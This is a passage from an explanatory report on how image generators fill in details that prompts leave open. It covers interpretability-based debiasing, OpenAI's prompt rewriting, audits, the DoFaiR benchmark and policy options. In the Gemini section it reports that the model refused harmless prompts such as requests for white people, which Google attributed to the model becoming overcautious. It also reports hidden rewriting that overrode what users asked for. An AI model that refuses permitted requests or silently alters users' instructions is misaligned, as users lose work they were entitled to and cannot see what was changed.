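The methods so far change the output without first finding out which parts of the network produce the bias. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start by looking for those parts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it may alter the background along with the person. Their method, DiffLens, first separates the activations into more specific features:

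1. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features. Only a few can be active at once, which encourages each feature to stand for one thing.
2. A classifier estimates how likely the picture is to show, say, a man. For each feature $s_i$, the method adds up how this estimate changes as all the features move from a baseline $s'$ to their actual values $s$:

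$$S(s_i) = (s_i - s_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + a(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\, da$$

3. The features with the highest totals over many generated images count as bias features.
4. During generation, the method multiplies those features by a constant or adds a constant to them, and converts the list back into ordinary activations.

If a feature has a value of 4, a baseline of 0 and an average slope of 0.05, its score is 0.2. That feature accounts for about 20 percentage points of the classifier's estimated probability that the picture shows a man. Multiplying the feature's value by 0.5 would roughly halve that contribution.

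Shi and colleagues have to find the features only once per model. They report that adjusting them changes the balance of groups while preserving image quality, and that different features control details such as hairstyle. This finer control is promising, but a constant that makes more of the generated nurses male would also apply when a user asks for a female nurse. The features also depend on the classifier, so someone has to choose the attribute in advance.

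### Wine glasses, clocks and other defaults

For all of these methods, someone must first name the default, in a table, a pair of prompts or a classifier's categories. Most of them could in principle handle objects as well as people. Orgad and colleagues showed this with roses, dogs and square pizzas. A developer could try the same edit with "a glass of wine" as the source and "a glass of wine filled to the brim" as the destination.

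However, such an edit can only produce what the model can already draw. In Orgad and colleagues' tests, success correlated strongly (0.73) with how well the unedited model followed the explicit prompt. If a model puts the wine below the rim even when the user asks for a full glass, the destination prompt is a poor target for the edit. An edit might vary the default clock time in Seedream 5 Pro, which draws requested times correctly, but it would probably not help Nano Banana Pro, which usually gets them wrong.

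Midjourney's stock pictures are even harder to correct. They come from prompts that the model hardly recognises, so there is no obvious word to edit. Lowering the guidance strength can weaken many defaults without anyone having to list them first, but it does so by reducing the prompt's influence on the image.

Users' access to the model is another limit. Fu and colleagues describe methods that edit embeddings as compatible with closed models, but they had to modify Stable Diffusion 3's software to accept edited embeddings. A user of GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2 can change only the prompt and the settings the company offers, so only the company could apply these corrections.

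## Who should decide what the prompt leaves open?

OpenAI and Google have both changed how their image systems draw people when the prompt doesn't say who those people are. Their accounts of these changes show how companies have made this decision for users so far.

### What OpenAI changed

In July 2022, OpenAI added a technique to DALL-E 2 for prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI said the aim was to reflect "the diversity of the world's population". The announcement gave no details of the method, but a spokesperson told New Scientist that the technique modified prompts. In OpenAI's internal tests, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

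Fraser and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 three months later. Its images for "portrait of a person" still skewed toward lighter skin, though less than those from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. This is only weak evidence that the technique worked, because the study used 24 images per system and none from before the change.

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes OpenAI's next approach. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT, which rewrites users' prompts for DALL·E 3, to describe more diverse people where the user hadn't specified them. On an internal test of how well the rewriting matched OpenAI's guidelines, the new instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewriting step by another language model would have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI released the version without it, citing speed, performance and user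 experience.

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning, introduce biases and go against the user's preferences. Early versions sometimes added people to a scene or gave human features to non-human things. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a January 2024 complaint from a developer who had asked for a picture of a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer asked whether their ethnicity could stay unspecified.

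The same article cites an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target image, and automatically rewriting their prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. That figure covers every kind of addition, not just demographic ones, but it shows how much rewriting can hurt users who already have a particular picture in mind.

OpenAI's standard for deciding what the prompt leaves open has also changed. In 2022, the standard was to match the world's population. According to Popular AI, Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben reported that instructions extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023 assigned different ancestries with "EQUAL probability", and that this rule was gone a month later. By 2025, OpenAI's eventual goal was to fit the picture to the user's location. For a user in Norway, matching the world's population would make most pictured firefighters Asian, while matching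 the user's location would make most of them white.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using Google's Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo (2024) reports that users who asked for people from history got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the pictures went viral and that Google paused all images of people on 22 February.

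The next day, a senior vice president at Google explained what had happened. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gives two causes:

1. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range.
2. Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

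Raghavan also said that users who ask Gemini for football players, or for someone walking a dog, may well want a range of people. But he said it should give users exactly what they ask for when they request "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting.

The two causes produced different kinds of failure. A prompt for a Viking doesn't mention race, so a system that draws a Black Viking has chosen an unstated detail badly, and it needs knowledge of history to choose better. Refusing to draw a white veterinarian goes against what the user typed, and the system only has to follow the prompt to fix that.

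Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better testing and launch procedures, according to NPR (2024). Google later brought back images of people with Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini*, the company cited better evaluation sets and "clear product principles", and told users to ask for a change if the first image wasn't what they wanted. This leaves users to notice the problem and ask for the correction.

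### What the companies disclose now

The most complete recent disclosure is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. OpenAI generated 20 images for each prompt in a set that included "a doctor" and "a happy person". It separately tested prompts where history or the wording determines who should appear, such as "the founding fathers".

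| Measure | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race in 20 images | 52% | 85% |
| Expected people shown, where context settles it | 92% | 97% |

The newer model did better on every measure, but more than half of the prompts still produced 20 people of the same gender. The gender measure is lenient, because 19 men and one woman count as a success. A model that drew a woman 3% of the time for every prompt would still succeed on about 46% of prompts ($1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$).

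The images in the 2023 trial were mostly female, while the later test of DALL-E 3 produced 86% men. The two results aren't comparable, because the trial images came from whatever users had asked for and OpenAI chose the prompts for the later test. But they show how easily a company can change what it finds about its own defaults by changing the prompts.

OpenAI wrote that its data doesn't imply a single "correct" balance of gender or race. It said the model should reflect a relevant range of possibilities instead of always choosing the most common one. It also said that when users specify an attribute, the model should follow them even if the result is historically inaccurate.

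The 2026 documents contain much less. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports any test of demographic defaults. Both concentrate on harmful content, such as sexual images and political deepfakes. Google promises "historically accurate scenes" in the *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and the cards for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), but gives no figures on who appears when the prompt doesn't specify. The two 2026 cards list an automatic test of diversity, but it covers the style of non-photographic images.

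Defaults can change between versions. In OpenAI's 2025 test, 19% of the individuals drawn by 4o image generation were Black, compared with about 2% in Balestri's audit of a later model, GPT Image 1.5. The prompts and labelling differed, so the two figures don't prove that the default changed. Only OpenAI could rerun its 2025 test on the newer models, and it hasn't published any such results.

Developers get better disclosure about rewriting than ordinary users do. OpenAI lets developers read the revised version of each prompt, so a developer can see that the rewriter added the word "Hispanic".

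### The cost in historical accuracy

Gemini's failure raised the question of how often a general request for diversity makes historical pictures wrong. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built DoFaiR, a benchmark of 756 entries, to measure this. Each entry names a historical event and a group of participants. GPT-4o proposed the events, then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders took part. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

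For each entry, an image model draws the participants and a face classifier lists the groups it finds. Two of the study's measures are easy to state. With seven possible racial groups (or two genders),

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups correctly present} + \text{groups correctly absent}}{\text{possible groups}}$$

$$\text{surplus} = \frac{\text{groups shown} - \text{groups that took part}}{\text{possible groups}}$$

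The founders of the United States were all white. If a picture of them includes white, Black and East Asian people, it correctly includes or leaves out five of the seven groups, so its accuracy is 71%. It wrongly includes the other two, so its surplus is 2/7, or 29%.

Wan and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 with and without wording like that Bansal and colleagues had tried: "if all individuals can be" a participant irrespective of race or gender. They then tried three ways of reducing the damage. In all three, a language model works on the prompt first.

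| Added to the prompt | Accuracy, race | Surplus, race | Accuracy, gender | Surplus, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| Diversity sentence | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 23.5% | 71.8% | 22.6% |
| The same, with facts the language model recalls | 60.9% | 26.3% | 78.1% | 10.4% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

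The diversity sentence lowered accuracy by between eight and nine points for both race and gender. In Stable Diffusion 2, it lowered accuracy by about three points for race and one for gender.

The study's headline figure, a 182% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, sounds far more dramatic. It averages increases of about 57% for race and 307% for gender in DALL-E 3, and the gender figure is large mainly because the surplus started at only 5.2%. The average also includes a row of DALL-E 3 results that matches a Stable Diffusion row on all four measures, probably because of a copying error. The table above omits that row, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

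DALL-E 3 was often wrong even without the diversity sentence. A surplus of 19% means about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture. Some of this surplus may come from the classifier, because a single mislabelled face in a crowd adds a group. If a picture has ten white faces and the classifier gets each wrong 5% of the time, 40% of such pictures will appear to contain somebody who isn't white. These errors affect the results with and without the sentence, so the increase is more reliable than the starting level.

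Asking the language model to think step by step helped with race but hardly with gender. Wan and colleagues found that the model could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event, then still plan to add women because the diversity sentence asked for them. Supplying facts from Wikipedia worked best, and raised accuracy above the level with no diversity sentence. But the benchmark's correct answers came from Wikipedia through the same search procedure, so the model was given something close to the correct answers. A fix that makes the founders white again might also make every nurse a woman, and DoFaiR wouldn't detect this because it covers only historical events.

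OpenAI's score of 97% on its own test suggests that the problem had become much smaller by 2025, at least for the kind of prompt OpenAI tried. But OpenAI didn't publish the full set of prompts, and they were probably easier than DoFaiR's, since DALL-E 3 already scored 92% on them.

### Five ways to fill the gap

There are at least five policies for choosing who appears when the prompt leaves this open, and they give different results for "a nurse" and "a German soldier in 1943".

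| Policy | "A nurse" | "A German soldier in 1943" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Half are men, and every race is equally common | Half are women, and most aren't white |
| Real-world proportions | Mostly women, in a mix that depends on the country | Nearly always a white man |
| The user's own context | A nurse like those where the user lives | The user's location is irrelevant |
| Several varied pictures | Nurses who differ in sex, age and race | White men who differ in age, rank and surroundings |
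| A clarifying question | The user chooses, or has no preference | A question about race would be pointless |

Equal shares keep every group from disappearing. They also shorten the longest average wait for users who want something in particular but haven't said so. Suppose 10% of nurses in a country are men. A user who wants a male nurse needs ten images on average to get one under real-world proportions ($1/0.1$), but only two under equal shares.

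But giving each group an equal share of the images ignores the rest of the prompt. With two sexes and seven racial groups, only one German soldier in 14 would be a white man, which is roughly the kind of result that embarrassed Google. The policy can work only if there is first some other way to decide which prompts it applies to.

Following real-world proportions requires no such exception for history. The German army had small units of Indian and Arab volunteers in 1943, but a model that followed the proportions would very rarely draw these soldiers. This policy is also arguably the most honest toward viewers, whose beliefs about a profession can shift after they see a set of pictures. For nurses, though, it has the same drawbacks as using workforce statistics as a baseline for measurement, such as having to choose a country and year.

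The choice between these two policies looks like one between fairness and accuracy, but for waiting times it's partly a false one. Let $w_i$ be the share of users who want option $i$, and $p_i$ the share of images that show it. The average wait over all users is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose 90% of the users with a preference want a woman and 10% want a man. If the model draws equal numbers, users generate two images on average to get the one they want. If it draws 90% women, the average is $0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1$, which is also two. The best split is proportional to the square root of each option's share of these users. Here that is 75% women and 25% men, with an average of 1.6 images. So even a developer who cares only about users' time should show the less popular option more often than users want it, though less than half the time. This calculation ignores viewers, and it requires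 knowing what users want, which isn't the same as knowing who works as a nurse.

Relying on the user's own context makes the most sense for details that vary by place. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that even "tall" means something different in Japan and in South Africa. A user in Manila who asks for a nurse probably expects a different uniform, and perhaps a different face, from a user in Oslo. However, the system has to guess that context from location or past requests, and people often make pictures of other places or for audiences elsewhere. A user's expectations may also be stereotypes, which matching pictures could strengthen. When the prompt supplies its own context, as a request for a German soldier in 1943 does, the user's location should have no influence.

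Hutchinson and colleagues favour showing several different pictures in many cases, an approach they call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". The user can choose one without having to describe it, and can see that the prompt left something open, which is hidden when there is only one picture. Newer products make this easier. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can produce up to eight images from one prompt, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026).

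The system has to plan the set as a whole, though. If each picture independently shows a woman 90% of the time, all eight nurses will be women in 43% of sets. Planning the set also means deciding what to vary. Two sexes, three age groups and seven racial groups make 42 combinations, so eight pictures can include every sex, age group and racial group but not every combination. Hutchinson and colleagues themselves say it is unclear what range of possibilities a set should cover. For the German soldier, that range includes a frightened 18-year-old and an officer in his fifties, but varying race would repeat Gemini's mistake.

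They also describe an alternative, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", in which the picture leaves open whatever the text does. For example, it can show a nurse as a stick figure or from behind. This approach would suit a hospital corridor sign but not a portrait, and it doesn't work for details such as how full a glass is.

Asking a clarifying question is the only one of the five policies that shows what the user wants before anything is drawn. It can also distinguish people who want a male nurse from people who don't mind. However, every user has to answer the question. Suppose that of 100 users who ask for a nurse, 20 care about the nurse's sex, and the first picture would suit 15 of those. Asking all 100 saves five users from trying again, so it's worthwhile only if another attempt is at least 20 times as much trouble as answering. That may be true for a printed brochure, but it's unlikely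 for a quick illustration.

A prompt also leaves open far too many details to ask about them all. Hahn and colleagues' importance scores offer a way to choose which ones to ask about, but their simulated user always had an answer, and a real user may not. For the German soldier, the useful question might be whether the picture is for a textbook or for a film set in an alternative history, because the answer would settle many details at once.

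The groups shown in the pictures have no say under any of these five policies, and their objections are often about how they are portrayed. A system could follow any of the policies and still draw every nurse as a doctor's smiling assistant.

For many objects, the dispute hardly arises. A working clock spends the same amount of time at every position, so showing every time equally often and matching real-world proportions both mean picking a time at random.

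### What the user states comes first

All five policies apply only to what the prompt leaves open. There is little disagreement that the image should show what the prompt states. Hutchinson and colleagues say that both of their approaches should show whatever the user specifies. Raghavan says the same about the white veterinarian, and FairPro's instructions include the same rule. OpenAI's version covers the hardest case. A user who asks for "a Black German soldier in 1943", perhaps to illustrate a novel or an article about Gemini, should get one, however unlikely the scene.

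The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race or sex, but the setting all but determines both. Every policy except strict equal shares leads to the same result here, and a supporter of equal shares could easily accept an exception for history. The policies really disagree only on prompts like "a nurse", where neither the words nor the setting determines these details. Even then, a system could combine the policies to some extent by using the prompt's context first, showing varied pictures when the user is choosing from a set, and asking questions only for expensive jobs.

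Hidden rewriting makes these cases harder to tell apart. If a language model turns "a German soldier in 1943" into "a Black German soldier in 1943", the image model receives the added word as if the user had typed it. An alignment score calculated on the rewritten prompt would not reveal the mistake, because the picture matches that prompt. An image model that follows instructions better would make this mistake more often.

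The problem therefore has to be fixed before the prompt reaches the image model. The rewriter could record which details came from the user, leave those unchanged, and check its own additions against the setting. The company could then show users the additions along with the picture, as OpenAI already does for developers. Someone who asked for a nurse would see that the system had added "a woman in her thirties", and could change it by typing one word. That is less work than answering a question beforehand, and users who don't mind the additions wouldn't have to do anything.

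When a prompt really leaves a detail open, the company still has to decide what appears first. It can publish the rule it uses and the resulting figures for each new model, as OpenAI partly did in 2025.
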